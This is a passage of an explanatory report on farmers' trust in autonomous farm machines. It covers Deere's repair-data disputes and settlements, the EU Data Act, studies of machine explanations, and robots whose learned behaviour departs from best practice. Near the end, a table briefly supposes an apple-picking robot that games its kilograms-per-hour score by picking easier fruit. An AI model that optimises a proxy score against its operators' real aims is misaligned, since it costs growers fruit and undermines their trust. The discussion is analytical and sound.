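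Some of these records stay on the machine until someone connects a cable. Others travel over the mobile network to the maker's servers, and the farmer reads them on the maker's website or app. The dealer may be able to see more, with better software. An agronomist or a lender sees the records only if the farmer or the maker shares them, and the farmer usually has no way to detect when the maker does.

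People often complain about all this under the single heading of "data", but it covers at least four practices.

| Practice | Example with a driverless sprayer | What would put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Denying access | The company keeps the map of where the machine sprayed | Letting the farmer download the map |
| Charging for access | The farmer can see the map for $500 a year | A lower price, or a clear statement of it before the sale |
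| Undisclosed use or sharing | The company gives the map to a chemical supplier without telling the farmer | Disclosure, and a chance to refuse |
| Withholding repair software | The sprayer stops with a fault that only a dealer can clear | Selling the farmer the dealer's software |

In Devitt's example, the company denies the farmer access to data and also charges for it. If the company states the charge before the sale, a farmer can dislike it without doubting the company's honesty. The company breaches integrity if it had promised the data for free, or if it waited until the farmer had no other picker before asking for money.

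Unlike withholding, undisclosed data sharing leaves the farmer with the map and a sprayer that runs well, so trust stays high until somebody finds out. A farmer's good access to their own records is therefore weak evidence that nobody else is using them.

### A repair that needs a dealer's computer

The best-documented dispute concerns repair software. Deere began fitting control units to its large tractors and combines in the late 1980s, and around 1999 it developed the Service ADVISOR program for its dealers. Technicians use it to read and clear fault codes, calibrate parts, install software and search a library of known fixes. Some replacement sensors and valves do not work until a technician has installed the right software on the control unit, so a farmer who has the part and the skill to fit it may still need the dealer.

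In 2017 Deere released a more limited version for farmers and independent mechanics. In 2025 the FTC reported its price as $3,160 for the first year and $2,560 for each renewal. This version could not install software on control units, and it gave no access to the library of fixes or to the Deere engineers who help dealers with difficult cases.

The FTC and a group of states sued Deere in January 2025. The amended complaint, filed in February, names Illinois, Arizona, Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin as plaintiffs alongside the FTC. The plaintiffs alleged that Deere had a monopoly because only Deere could make a complete repair program and it supplied that program only to its dealers. The dealers therefore did all the repairs that needed the program, generally at $130 to $200 an hour. One of Deere's analyses found that independent mechanics charged less on average in all but two states.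 Dealers also nearly always fitted Deere's parts, which cost more than generic ones.

Farmers often could not tell in advance which repairs they could finish. Across 14 families of equipment, the plaintiffs identified 2,958 fault codes that only a dealer could resolve. Just 185 of them, or 6%, came with a message telling the owner to contact a dealer. A Deere witness said the company kept no general list of which codes a customer could resolve alone. Someone supervising a driverless tractor remotely would have the same problem, since a code on their phone would not show whether to drive out and fix the machine or wait for a dealer.

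The complaint also quotes a Deere employee on the farmers' version of the program. The employee expected its price to put off nearly all customers, "but then we can't be accused of not making it available." In the employee's experience, the program did not reduce the dealers' repair business, but it greatly reduced complaints from customers about "being held captive by John Deere". The FTC chose these quotations to win a case, and no trial has tested them. If the employee was right, complaints fell while farmers remained almost as dependent on dealers as before, so a company could easily be wrong to take fewer complaints as a sign that it had regained its customers' trust.

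Deere called the lawsuit baseless and argued that it could not monopolise repair services because it does not provide them directly, according to CBS News' *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*. Its dealers are mostly separate businesses. Judge Iain Johnston refused to dismiss the case in June 2025, as Equipment World's *Deere to Settle “Right to Repair” Class Action Lawsuit for $99M* reports, but that ruling did not settle whether the allegations are true. That August, Deere replaced the farmers' version with a new program, Operations Center PRO Service, which lets owners install software when they replace electronic parts.

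### The $99 million class settlement

Farmers had also sued in 2022, and their cases ended up before the same judge. Deere settled them in April 2026, agreeing to pay $99 million and provide digital repair tools for ten years. John Deere's *Deere & Company Reaches Settlement in Repair Services Antitrust Litigation* (2026) stresses that the deal involves no finding of wrongdoing. The settlement covers people who paid Deere's dealers for certain repairs to large farm equipment between 10 January 2018 and 18 May 2026.

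John Deere's $99 million right-to-repair settlement looks generous by the usual standard, but it falls well short of what farmers had overpaid. Thubron, in *John Deere will pay $99 million in right-to-repair lawsuit, but admits nothing*, cites court filings that put it at roughly 26% to 53% of the overcharges, which implies a total of about $187 million to $381 million. A news report quoted by Tsai (2026), in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*, gives 5% to 15% as the typical range.

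Farmers will not receive the whole sum, however. *John Deere Settlement* (2026), a guide from the campaign group Farm Action, which supports farmers' right to repair, lists lawyers' fees of up to $45 million and expenses of up to $6 million. If the court allows both in full, at most $48 million will remain, or about 13% to 26% of the estimated overcharges.

The class has more than 200,000 members. In *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement*, 404 Media put the average payment at $395, assuming that $79 million would remain after legal fees. With the maximum fees and expenses, the average would be $240 or less. Both averages assume that everyone files a claim. Members who don't file get nothing, and their share goes to those who do. Unless they leave the class, they still give up their right to sue over the same matters.

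Payments depend on the hours of dealer labour a farmer paid for, so the formula excludes what dealers charged for parts. Repair campaigner Willie Cade objected in an interview with 404 Media that only Deere holds the labour data. If he is right, farmers who have lost their invoices must rely on Deere's records to learn what Deere owes them.

Jared Wilson of Missouri, one of the farmers who led the lawsuit, has formally objected that the compensation is inadequate. Judge Johnston nevertheless renewed his preliminary approval of the settlement in August, finding "no obvious reasons to doubt its fairness", according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026). Objections closed on 4 December, and claims are due by 31 December. The judge will consider final approval at a hearing on 19 January 2027.

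### The ten-year FTC settlement

The second settlement, which the FTC announced on 8 July 2026, concerns future repairs. For ten years, Deere must offer owners and independent mechanics the same repair resources it gives its dealers. Owners and mechanics will be able to clear fault codes, install software on new electronic parts, restart a machine after an emissions fault shuts it down, and search Deere's manuals and known fixes. Dealers may not retaliate against customers who do their own repairs.

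The parties set out the details in a *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), filed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. Owners must be able to see a machine's live and stored readings, its location and Deere's alerts about the machine's condition. Deere has to charge "fair and reasonable" prices, which depend on seven factors, including what dealers pay and what owners can afford. It must report regularly to the FTC and the states on its prices and owners' complaints, and officials can inspect its records on five days' notice. If Deere breaks the terms, the court can extend them.

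Deere neither admits nor denies the allegations. In a statement quoted in Power Progress' *Deere, FTC settle farmer's right to repair dispute* (2026), it described the agreement as formalising a commitment it already had. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had opposed filing the lawsuit in 2025 and maintains that it interrupted talks that could have helped farmers sooner (Ferguson, 2026).

Critics of the class settlement mostly prefer this one. 404 Media praises its clearer definition of a fair price, its coverage of future tools and its provisions for enforcement. This settlement also leaves farmers free to bring their own claims. In July, Deere and the farmers' lawyers agreed to interpret the repair terms of both settlements identically, which removed part of the difference between them.

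The FTC settlement pays farmers nothing, and the $1 million that Deere owes the states is for the states' costs. It also lets Deere give a new tool to up to half of its dealers' locations before it has to offer the tool to anyone else. An outside company that makes engines for a few Deere models, and is not named in the public version of the settlement, must approve some repair functions before owners can have them. Other functions are not due until 31 December 2026, including offline diagnosis and reprogramming, which matter when a tractor breaks down where there is no phone signal.

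The settlement fully covers only one of the four practices. It lets owners see their machines' readings, but its terms are about repair and do not limit what Deere may do with crop records.

The order will have the force of law only once Judge Johnston signs it, but Deere has agreed to follow it in the meantime. The FTC still listed the case as pending at the end of July.

Farmers have been slow to use the existing tools. Tsai quotes a WIRED reporter, Boone Ashworth, who found in September that, by Deere's count, PRO Service had about a thousand daily users after a year. That is very few compared with 1.8 million machines, but most machines do not need software repairs on a given day. Ashworth suspected that many customers did not know the program existed. Others may be content with their dealer, or may doubt that the new program does what the old one could not. The number of users is not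 enough to tell which of these reasons apply.

Nobody in either case measured trust. The plaintiffs had to show harm to competition, which means higher prices, slower repairs and fewer repairers to choose from. A company can overcharge openly, and a farmer who resents the bill may still believe everything the dealer says. The dispute over whether Deere gave its real reasons is the part of the case most relevant to integrity.

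### Safety, emissions and trade secrets

Makers have reasons other than profit for restricting access to data and repair tools. An owner with full access could disable an engine's emissions controls, which would increase pollution. A mechanic could calibrate a camera wrongly and leave a driverless tractor unable to detect a person, and the maker might be blamed. Makers also want to keep rivals from seeing software that took years to write.

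The FTC alleged that Deere used such reasons as a pretext. Its complaint quotes a Deere employee who wrote that "the strategy we use" against repair laws "is the Clean Air Act", the main US air pollution law. It also alleges that other employees knew of official guidance that owners should have the same emissions repair tools as dealers. The FTC also noted that a dealer's technician installs finished software without seeing the source code, which weakens the trade secrets argument. Deere could have been sincerely worried about emissions and still found those worries convenient, so the messages are weaker evidence of its motives than the FTC wanted.

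A farmer can ask whether a company's reason for withholding something fits what is withheld. The danger of a badly calibrated camera may justify limiting who can change the obstacle-detection settings, but it doesn't justify hiding the log of what the camera detected. Trade secrecy may be a good reason to withhold how a sprayer recognises weeds, but it is a much poorer reason to withhold how much herbicide the sprayer applied. When a company gives the same reason for everything it withholds, a farmer has grounds for suspicion, though not proof. Withholding logs is also one source of opaque behaviour, because an operator without the log cannot find out why the machine stopped.

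### What farmers have told researchers about their data

Research with farmers has mostly examined the related problem of their reluctance to hand their data to companies. In *Farmers and their data*, Wiseman, Sanderson and colleagues (2019) combined a survey of 1,000 Australian producers with an analysis of the laws and contracts that apply to them. They trace much of the reluctance to a lack of trust in the companies that collect, combine and share farm data, and also blame unclear terms on ownership, privacy and liability.

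Jakku, Taylor and colleagues (2019) interviewed growers and others in the Australian grain industry. Their title, *If they don't tell us what they do with it, why would we trust them?*, sums up the main worry. Interviewees wanted to know what companies did with farm data and whether farmers would get a fair share of the benefit.

These results support part of Devitt's claim, because people who worry about undisclosed use do connect it with trust. The survey reached many producers but could explore each one's reasons only briefly, while the interviews explored reasons among fewer people. Neither study followed farmers before and after a company withheld something from them, so existing distrust could also explain the worry. A farmer who already dislikes a company may be suspicious of a vague contract that a loyal customer would readily sign. The studies also dealt with digital farming in general,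 where a person usually still drives the tractor. An operator who depends on a machine's records to know what happened overnight might care more about losing access to them.

A grower who suspects that a company will sell the orchard's yield figures may refuse to share them, which may leave the company with too little data to improve its robotic picker. Giving growers access to their own data would not solve this if they mainly object to who else can see it.

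### Staying with a maker one distrusts

Many farmers who lose trust in a manufacturer because it withholds data or repair tools cannot easily switch to another. The FTC listed the obstacles to leaving Deere: new machines priced at hundreds of thousands of dollars each, time spent learning to use them, the loss of data from the old ones, and the difficulty of making two brands work together. Deere estimates that a combine lasts 17 years on average. A farmer who bought one in 2018 and fell out with the dealer a year later may not replace it until the mid-2030s.

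Sales are a poor measure of trust in this market, because withholding data can increase farmers' reliance on a company while reducing their trust in it. Suppose a farmer has ten years of yield maps in a company's system and can't move them elsewhere. Each year the farmer may trust the company less but have more to lose by leaving, and so still look like a loyal customer to the company.

Small, easy choices would be better evidence of whether farmers trust a maker. A farmer who has lost trust might switch off data sharing, keep a separate record of yields or take every optional repair to an independent mechanic. 404 Media has reported strong demand for a new tractor without the electronics. Some of those buyers may be avoiding makers they distrust, while others may just want a cheaper tractor they can repair themselves.

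Devitt expects a loss of trust to lead people to reject the technology. This could still hold where farmers have few makers to choose from, but the rejection may come years late, or only from farmers who can afford it. Driverless kits may test this sooner than whole tractors, because a farmer can remove a kit and go back to driving.

### The EU Data Act, farm-data codes and certification

The European Union's Data Act gives users of connected products, including tractors, a legal right to the data their machines generate. It was adopted in 2023 and has applied since 12 September 2025. As adopted, it requires this access to be free of charge and, where relevant, in real time. A farmer can also tell the maker to send the data to someone else, such as an agronomist or an independent mechanic, though the maker may charge that recipient a reasonable fee. Before a sale, the seller must explain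 what data the product will generate and how the buyer can get it.

Under these rules, the maker of Devitt's fruit picker could not charge a European grower to see the robot's readings. The right does not cover everything the company works out from those readings, so it could still sell advice on which trees to prune. The Act also addresses undisclosed use by requiring a maker to have a contract with the user before using the machine's non-personal data for its own purposes, though this offers weak protection if users don't read the contract. The Act does not require a maker to hand over its repair software.

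Makers can still restrict access to data if it would undermine a product's legally required security and seriously endanger people. They normally have to release data that contain trade secrets once the user agrees to keep the secrets confidential, and can refuse only in exceptional cases, when serious economic damage is highly likely. A farmer may not use the data to build a competing machine.

Voluntary codes contain some of the same provisions. In the United States, farm organisations and technology companies agreed on privacy and security principles for farm data in 2014. European farmers' and manufacturers' associations signed a code on sharing farm data by contract in 2018. Under both, farmers have a leading say over data from their farms, and companies are expected to explain how they use it. Ag Data Transparent, an American certification scheme, has companies answer questions about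 what data they collect and whom they share it with. A reviewer checks the answers against the company's contracts, and companies that pass can display a seal. Devitt similarly recommends that makers of farm robots align their products with codes of ethics and show users that they have done so.

Deere's history with repair shows that a voluntary promise may change little. In 2023 it signed a memorandum with the American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest US farm organisation, about access to repair tools. The FTC alleged that Deere then treated its limited program as enough to satisfy the memorandum, and that it cited the memorandum when lobbying against state repair laws. The proposed order would give farmers more reason to believe Deere, because outsiders could inspect its records and take it back to court, making a broken promise expensive.

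Evidence that any of these measures restores trust is thin. The Data Act's requirement to design products for easy access applies only to those that reach the market after 12 September 2026, so tractors built to meet it have not yet been used for a spring planting. A company's signature on a code shows what it has promised, and the number of certified companies shows how many sought certification, but neither measures farmers' trust.

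Researchers could test a seal by showing farmers two data contracts, one that protects them well and one that protects them badly, each with and without the seal. If the seal raised trust in both contracts equally, it would make farmers more trusting without helping them tell a good company from a bad one.

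## Why unexplained actions reduce trust

A system shows *opaque behaviour* when the operator cannot find out the reasons for its actions, or when it holds information that it does not show. Even if a company hands over every record its machine keeps, the operator may still not understand what the machine does. Devitt counts a robot that "acts mysteriously" as showing a loss of integrity. This is a strong claim, because a farmer who doesn't know why a tractor stopped is still far from thinking its maker dishonest.

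### Secrecy, missing knowledge and complexity

A system's behaviour can be opaque for three reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. Somebody may be keeping the explanation secret, the operator may lack the technical knowledge to understand it, or the software may be too complex for anyone to explain fully. The researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished these reasons in 2016 in her work on machine learning.

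One example of secrecy is a log of a tractor's stops that only a dealer can open. The remedy is a contract or law that requires disclosure. A clearer app would not help, because the company has chosen not to include why the tractor stopped.

In *Kissan-Dost* (2026), a trial on two farms, the problem was that staff lacked the knowledge to interpret the data. Researchers gave the farms a web dashboard of sensor readings. The managers were comfortable with smartphones, but they opened the dashboard only occasionally and said that interpreting its graphs took agronomic expertise. The workers largely ignored it. Nobody had hidden anything from the staff, who needed plain language, some training or somebody to ask. The researchers also built a chatbot.

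Complexity is harder to fix. Suppose a sprayer has learned from thousands of pictures to tell weeds from crops. Engineers can inspect every number inside its software and still be unable to say why it sprayed a particular bean seedling. The review *Multi-Source Perception, Intelligent Decision-Making, and Precision Control for Autonomous Agricultural Systems* (2026) describes the same difficulty with models that schedule irrigation or vary fertiliser across a field. These models can predict accurately, but their output is hard to connect to what is happening in the crop.

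The newest robot software may be even harder to explain. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) survey large models that can each control many kinds of robot. They point out that such a model may work as one general mechanism or as a collection of specialised ones. Until researchers know which, they probably won't be able to tell a farmer exactly why a robot made a particular turn.

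Operators who can't get a full explanation of a machine's actions need other evidence to judge whether to trust it. They could ask for test results from fields like their own, or firm limits on what the machine may do, such as a maximum spray rate. A partial explanation, such as a picture highlighting the leaf that set off the nozzle, can also help.

Companies may claim that a system is too complex to explain when they simply want to keep its workings secret. But even a maker that cannot explain how its cameras recognise a person can report that the cameras made the tractor stop.

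### From an unexplained stop to a suspected motive

Devitt does not spell out how a mystery becomes a loss of integrity, but the argument could run like this:

1. When a machine surprises its operator, the operator looks for a cause.
2. Without an explanation, the operator cannot tell an error from a choice.
3. If somebody chose the behaviour, and the choice goes against the operator's interests, it reflects on that person's integrity.
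4. The operator may therefore take an honest fault for a bad motive.

Suppose a driverless tractor stops planting at midnight, with rain due at dawn. The app shows only the word "Stopped". The farmer drives 20 minutes to the field, walks round the tractor, finds nothing wrong and restarts it with a swipe. It then runs until morning. More than one cause would fit what the farmer saw.

| Cause of the stop | Error or choice? | What the farmer might do if told |
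|---|---|---|
| Dew blurred a camera, then cleared | Error | Wipe the lenses at dusk |
| The satellite correction signal dropped out | Error, perhaps another company's | Complain to the signal provider |
| The maker set the cameras to stop for anything doubtful | Choice, partly to protect people | Accept it, or ask for a different setting |
| The maker paused the tractor until a payment cleared | Choice, to protect its income | Look for another maker |

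The cautious camera setting complicates the third premise. The maker chose it, and the farmer lost an hour of planting as a result, but it also protects people walking across the field and the farmer, who would have to answer for an accident. To establish bad faith, the farmer therefore has to know whom a choice was meant to benefit, as well as that somebody made it.

The second premise supports the conclusion less well than it seems to, because people who cannot identify a cause often guess an innocent one. *PlantPal* (2025) describes a garden robot that people shared and controlled through an app. One user wanted to water some plants in the evening, found a long queue of tasks, and supposed that the robot was busy with other people's plants. Another thought the watering looked too rough for seedlings. Both were puzzled or uneasy, but neither accused anyone of bad faith in these remarks.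 Users also have much less money at stake with a garden robot than farmers do with a planter.

Whether a farmer suspects a motive should depend on how much they already suspected the maker and how unusual it is for an explanation to be missing. Suppose the farmer believes that out of every 1,000 times the tractor stops, 980 are caused by faults and 20 serve the maker at the farmer's expense. The tractor usually gives a reason, so only 10% of the stops caused by faults are unexplained. The farmer thinks the maker would leave out the reason for 80% of the self-serving stops. That makes 98 unexplained faults and 16 unexplained self-serving stops. The probability that an unexplained stop is self-serving is 16/114, or about 14%, up from 2% before the farmer noticed that the reason was missing.

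If the tractor never gave a reason for any stop, the farmer would learn nothing from a missing one, and the probability would stay at 2%. A missing explanation is therefore most suspicious on a machine that normally provides one. Once a maker starts explaining its machine's stops, it has to keep doing so, or an explanation lost to poor phone signal could look like concealment. Even at 14%, the farmer should still think an honest fault is much more likely.

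Some people doubt a system's motives before they hear a reason for its actions. Students did so in Kox and colleagues' explosives missions, at least until the guide named its sensor as the cause.

An unexplained stop can also reduce trust without making the farmer suspect anybody. A farmer who knows that dew caused the stop will trust the tractor less on dewy nights, but one who doesn't know the cause has to trust it less every night, because it could stop again at any time. Opaque behaviour may reduce trust more often through this loss of confidence in the tractor's competence than through suspicion.

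### Why farmers trust satellite steering

People can trust technology they cannot explain. Many farmers let a tractor steer itself all day, though few could explain how its satellite receiver works out its position to within a few centimetres.

One answer is that automatic systems such as auto-steer are, according to Devitt, predictable. A driver needs only a rough *mental model*, a personal understanding of how the machine works that helps predict what it will do next. A driver who knows that the tractor follows the line can predict where it will be in ten seconds without knowing anything about satellites.

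Automatic steering has other advantages over the tractor that stopped at midnight. A driver in the cab sees it drift within seconds, a crooked pass usually does little harm, and the technology has a long record. The midnight stop was a surprise, it came when an hour's delay mattered, and the farmer had perhaps one season's experience with the machine. Surprise, high stakes and a short or poor record could explain much of the distrust that people attribute to opacity.

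Farmers' choices fit this view. Science Societies, a publisher for American crop and soil scientists, reports that farmers have widely adopted auto-steer but not variable-rate fertilising, which changes the dose from one part of a field to another. A farmer can see whether auto-steer drove in a straight line, but can't tell whether a corner of the field needed less nitrogen until harvest, if at all, because the weather also affects the yield. But variable-rate fertilising may have spread slowly for reasons unrelated to trust, such as its cost.

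A good record does not persuade everyone. Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Aversion in Farmers’ Intention to Use Decision Support Tools*, asked 250 German arable farmers what they would pay for advice from a human adviser or AI software on spraying wheat against fungal disease. Farmers saw how often each had improved results in the past (85%, 90% or 95% of the time) and read that the two were otherwise the same.

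Farmers who were more anxious about AI would pay less for the software relative to the adviser, even when both had the same record. The survey included no reasons for the advice from either, though farmers may have assumed that they could question a person. These preliminary results about hypothetical purchases suggest that some farmers need more than a success rate, but they don't show that those farmers need an explanation.

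Opacity seems to matter most when a system does something unexpected. *Scale, trust, and the digital divide*, a review of AI in farming, says that farmers hesitate when advice departs from their experience and nobody can explain how the software reached it. Farmers hardly need a reason for advice that matches what they already planned to do. This would explain why the same person can be content with a satellite receiver but furious with a tractor that stops without explanation.

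### What explanations changed in experiments

An explanation could make people trust a machine more, help them use it correctly or make their work easier. In laboratory studies, these effects often have not occurred together.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) measured all three in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. They had 193 people, mostly students, choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 120 simulated missions. Software recommended one. Half the participants saw how the software had scored each vehicle on time, fuel and how easily others could detect it. The other half also saw how it had worked out the scores, including which hazards it had considered. Within each half, the software was 65% reliable for some people and 90% reliable for the rest.

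| Measure | Scores only | Scores and working |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted, and its information judged correctly | 88% | 94% |
| Time for a correct decision | 18.0 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 57.6 | 53.0 |
| Bad advice rejected, with the 90% reliable software | 67% | 65% |

People who saw the software's working used good advice better, decided faster and found the task slightly easier, but they trusted the software no more than people who did not see it. Trust depended on reliability, averaging 2.30 out of 5 for the less reliable software and 3.14 for the more reliable. This fits the satellite steering example, in which farmers trust a good record without understanding the technology.

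The result may not carry over fully to farms, because participants learned after every mission whether the advice had been right, so they hardly needed an explanation to judge the software. A farmer who won't know for three weeks whether the seed was planted properly might depend on explanations more. Both groups also saw some of the software's reasoning, so the experiment compared a fair amount of explanation with a larger amount and did not test a machine that gives none.

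People who saw the software's explanations were no better at rejecting bad advice. They rejected 76% of bad recommendations from the less reliable software but only 65% from the more reliable software. Gegoff and colleagues did not track where people looked, but they suspect that people stopped examining the explanations once the software had proved dependable. If so, explanations are least likely to be useful on very reliable machines, because operators have stopped expecting their rare mistakes.

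*Transparent systems, opaque results*, the study of the computer aid Caskade, tested a shorter kind of explanation. Caskade advised 56 students on how to steer a ship clear of another, and half of them also saw its confidence in each recommendation as a percentage. Those who saw the percentages followed wrong advice more often, 60.6% of the time compared with 51.3% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups followed correct advice at nearly the same rate, 76.2% and 74.5% respectively. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

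The percentages themselves may have been part of the problem.

| Difficulty of the problem | Confidence shown | How often Caskade was right |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 65–69% | 59% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 73% |
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% |

The display showed only slightly higher confidence on problems Caskade always got right than on those it got wrong 40% of the time, so even a student who read it carefully would have had little idea when to overrule the advice. A farm machine's confidence score would be more useful if the maker calibrated it against results, so that "90% sure" meant right nine times in ten.

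Telling people beforehand how the aid worked looked more promising. In another experiment, 72 students learned at the start which factors Caskade weighed, including the navigation rule about passing behind the other ship. They followed wrong advice 68% of the time, compared with 85% in an earlier study, and their overall rate of following its advice to turn was slightly higher. However, the earlier version of Caskade had not used the navigation rule, so the improvement could have come from either the changed software or the explanation. Students who trusted Caskade more tended to follow it more, but trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (a correlation of 0.45).

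Research on explanations is more encouraging overall than these error trials suggest. The Caskade paper cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which more transparent automation gave large gains in accuracy and medium gains in speed. But wrong advice remains difficult to deal with, and *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports the same failure in a very different task, choosing job applicants.

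These results suggest that if the midnight tractor gave its reason for acting, this would save the farmer time and prevent some needless interference. It would be less likely to help the farmer notice that the tractor had kept going when it should have stopped.

### What farmers want explained

Farmers differ widely in how much explanation they want. Girmay, Droste and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability Needs in Agriculture*, showed 40 German dairy farmers imaginary computer assessments about feeding, breeding and animal health. For each assessment, the farmers chose their preferred explanation from five that varied in detail. The researchers then grouped the farmers into five types based on their answers.

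A quarter of the farmers wanted detailed reasons for the system's advice and full information about their data. Another seven (17.5%) wanted short explanations of everything. A further quarter wanted reasons for advice on breeding or health, where they felt less sure, but not on feeding, which they knew well. Not wanting explanations about feeding is understandable but slightly awkward, because farmers who know feeding well are best able to spot a bad reason for feeding advice.

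Older farmers tended to want less technical detail about feeding (a correlation of −0.34). The researchers tested many correlations in a small group, so some probably arose by chance.

Girmay and Möhrle (2025), in *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany*, compared ways of explaining a warning that a cow may have mastitis, an udder infection. Fourteen farmers rated four formats from 1 to 5. The clearest was a list of rules showing whether each reading was within its healthy range, with a median of 5 for clarity. A few plain sentences came next with 4.5, but both formats got 4 for trust. A comparison with the rest of the herd got 4 for clarity and 3.5 for trust. Differences this small mean little with 14 people.

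Thirteen employees of dairy software companies also guessed what farmers would like. Six chose the rules as the best format, and some thought farmers wanted the shortest text. But many of the farmers preferred a chart of how each cow's readings had changed, and one complained that the text lacked detail. Several wanted to switch between formats. A tractor maker could similarly show a one-line reason for a stop and let the farmer tap it to see the pictures and readings.

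Farmers in these studies said what they would like and how much they would trust an imaginary system. The studies did not measure whether farmers made better decisions. A dairy farmer can also walk over and examine the cow, while someone supervising a tractor from home can check only the screen.

### Video, stop reasons and logs

Panfilov and Mann tested live video, which seems the obvious substitute for being in the cab, using a simulated control screen for an autonomous farm machine. Participants spent about 70% of their time watching the graphical indicators, but more than three-quarters said the video helped them understand what the machine was doing and made them feel more secure. Panfilov's thesis, *Determining the importance of real-time visual information*, concludes that video matters less for supervision than the indicators do.

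Viewing time is a doubtful measure of importance, because one glance at a picture may answer a question that an hour of watching dials could not. People who feel secure also don't necessarily catch faults. Participants wanted video either all the time or on demand, and on demand seems better for someone with other work to do.

A camera also has to show what the supervisor needs to see. Edet and Mann (2020), in *Visual Information Requirements for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, observed a sprayer operator who moved his attention among nine areas and spent 39% of his time looking ahead. Some of that was presumably for steering, so a remote supervisor who no longer steers may need to see less of the view ahead and more of the nozzles.

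Screens can also show how a machine has interpreted its surroundings. *Agibot* (2026) describes a research robot with a web dashboard that shows camera views, speed, distances and the state of its controller. A small display and a coloured light on the robot show which crop arrangement its software has detected. Somebody standing nearby can compare the light with the plants and see at once if the software is wrong, although the light doesn't explain how the software reached its conclusion. When the robot makes a mistake, the operator can then tell whether it detected the wrong arrangement or detected the right one and responded wrongly.

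People seem to like feedback about a robot's guesses at what they want. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), 25 people used a joystick to share control with a robot that tried to infer their intentions. In each of two tasks, only three preferred an interface without this feedback. These preferences do not show that the feedback made them better supervisors.

For the midnight stop, the most useful display might be a short message such as "Left front camera blurred, third time tonight", with the blurred picture attached. The farmer could check the problem in the picture and decide whether to drive out. The message should come from the same record that triggered the stop, because separate software that wrote a plausible reason afterwards could mislead the farmer more than the word "Stopped" alone.

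Logs are more useful after an unexplained action than during it. *Identifying systemic risks and mitigation strategies of artificial intelligence in agriculture* recommends that AI software store the pictures of the disease, its estimated probabilities and the weather when it proposes a pesticide. A similar log for a tractor would let a farmer test a suspicion about why it stops. Stops that cluster on damp nights would suggest a camera problem, while stops that cluster around a payment date would raise the question of whether they were deliberate.

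An outsider can check whether farmers understand such messages. agrifoodTEF's *AI Explainability Audit* reviews an AI system's explanations for clarity and bias without needing its code or raw data. This makes the audit easier for a company to accept but limits its ability to detect false explanations. If a manufacturer paused tractors over unpaid bills and labelled the stops "camera blurred", farmers would understand the message, but only someone who could compare it with the machine's records would discover that it was false.

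### A person's check in place of an explanation

Most people take medicine without knowing how it works because they trust whoever prescribed it. A farmer might accept a machine's advice in the same way if a competent person had checked it.

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Pezego-HITL*, tested a pest-control app in Ghana. A farmer photographs the damage, a language model drafts advice, and a government extension officer (an agricultural adviser) can approve or change it. After using the app, 36 smallholders in the Ashanti region answered a questionnaire. All but two agreed that knowing an officer had checked the advice made them trust it more, and the average response was 4.50 out of 5.

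Li and colleagues conclude that the officer's check is the main source of farmers' trust, but their survey cannot show this. No comparison group received unchecked advice, and the wording of the statement about the check strongly encouraged agreement. The same farmers also gave 4.31 to a statement that they trusted the app's recommendations, with no mention of an officer. They had seen the app at training and demonstration sessions, and its developers ran the study. The survey suggests that these farmers welcomed the check, but not how much trust it added.

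The evidence that the check improved the advice is stronger. Officers reviewed 135 reports during their training and made substantive changes to 19 (14%). In 16 of those, they corrected or added to the advice on which pesticide to use or how much. An explanation might have made the original drafts more convincing without improving them.

Officers can check only so much advice, because each supported an average of about 1,480 farmers. To save time, the system stores approved advice and reuses it when the crop, pest and growth stage match and the case is otherwise similar. In a simulation of 1,240 queries, it answered almost 60% this way. The paper describes stored advice as going out directly, but also describes officers checking recommendations before farmers receive them. If a farmer is told that an officer checked the advice, the officer may therefore have approved the same words for a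 different farm, which is weaker assurance than the farmer might assume.

University of Vermont's *farm advisors trust their gut over algorithms now* describes a study in which more than 2,000 North American crop advisers compared hypothetical AI tools and preferred those that let them edit recommendations and verify them in the field. The advisers had a professional interest in stating this preference, since such tools keep them in work.

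Staff at Blue River, which John Deere owns, already do a version of this check for driverless tractors by looking at pictures of obstacles. They could also look at the midnight tractor's cameras and tell the farmer within minutes that a lens was wet, without having to explain the software. This would deal with most doubts about competence. But a farmer who suspected Deere's motives would be asking Deere's own staff for reassurance. That farmer would need someone with access to the logs who was independent of the company, as Ghana's extension officers are because they are civil servants.

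## Learned behaviour that contradicts the operator's expectations

Devitt imagines a fruit-picking robot that has learned to pick fruit x, y and z when best practice is to pick p, q and r. Devitt expects trust to suffer most when a machine does a job differently from how a person would.

But best practice may be wrong, or may suit people better than robots, so an operator who corrects every departure from it will miss some improvements. Accepting every departure, however, will eventually lead to lost fruit.

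### How training produces surprising behaviour

Engineers write the rules of an automatic machine by hand, whereas *learned behaviour* comes from training. In one common method, people label thousands of pictures of fruit as ripe or unripe, and a program adjusts the software's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. In another, called reinforcement learning, the software tries different actions, gets a score for the results and adjusts itself to score higher. Neither method requires the software to work as a farmer would.

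Much of this practice takes place in simulation. Wageningen University & Research (WUR), in the Netherlands, trained a greenhouse climate controller this way and reports running millions of simulations. Mondaq's *From The Factory Floor To The Greenhouse* (2026) describes similar training for greenhouse robots, on simulated plants that vary in height, leaf angle and fruit position. Software trained this way may have tried combinations that no grower has, but it may also have picked up errors from the simulation.

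Suppose an operator expects an apple-picking robot to take the reddest fruit first and leave the paler fruit for a second pass. Instead, the robot skips red apples and picks pale ones from inside the tree. This behaviour has at least four possible causes.

| Cause | What happened in training | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A better method | The software learned that pale apples on these trees soften first and will not store if left | Change the farm's practice |
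| A different goal | The company scored the robot on kilograms per hour, and the pale apples are easier to reach | Change the score |
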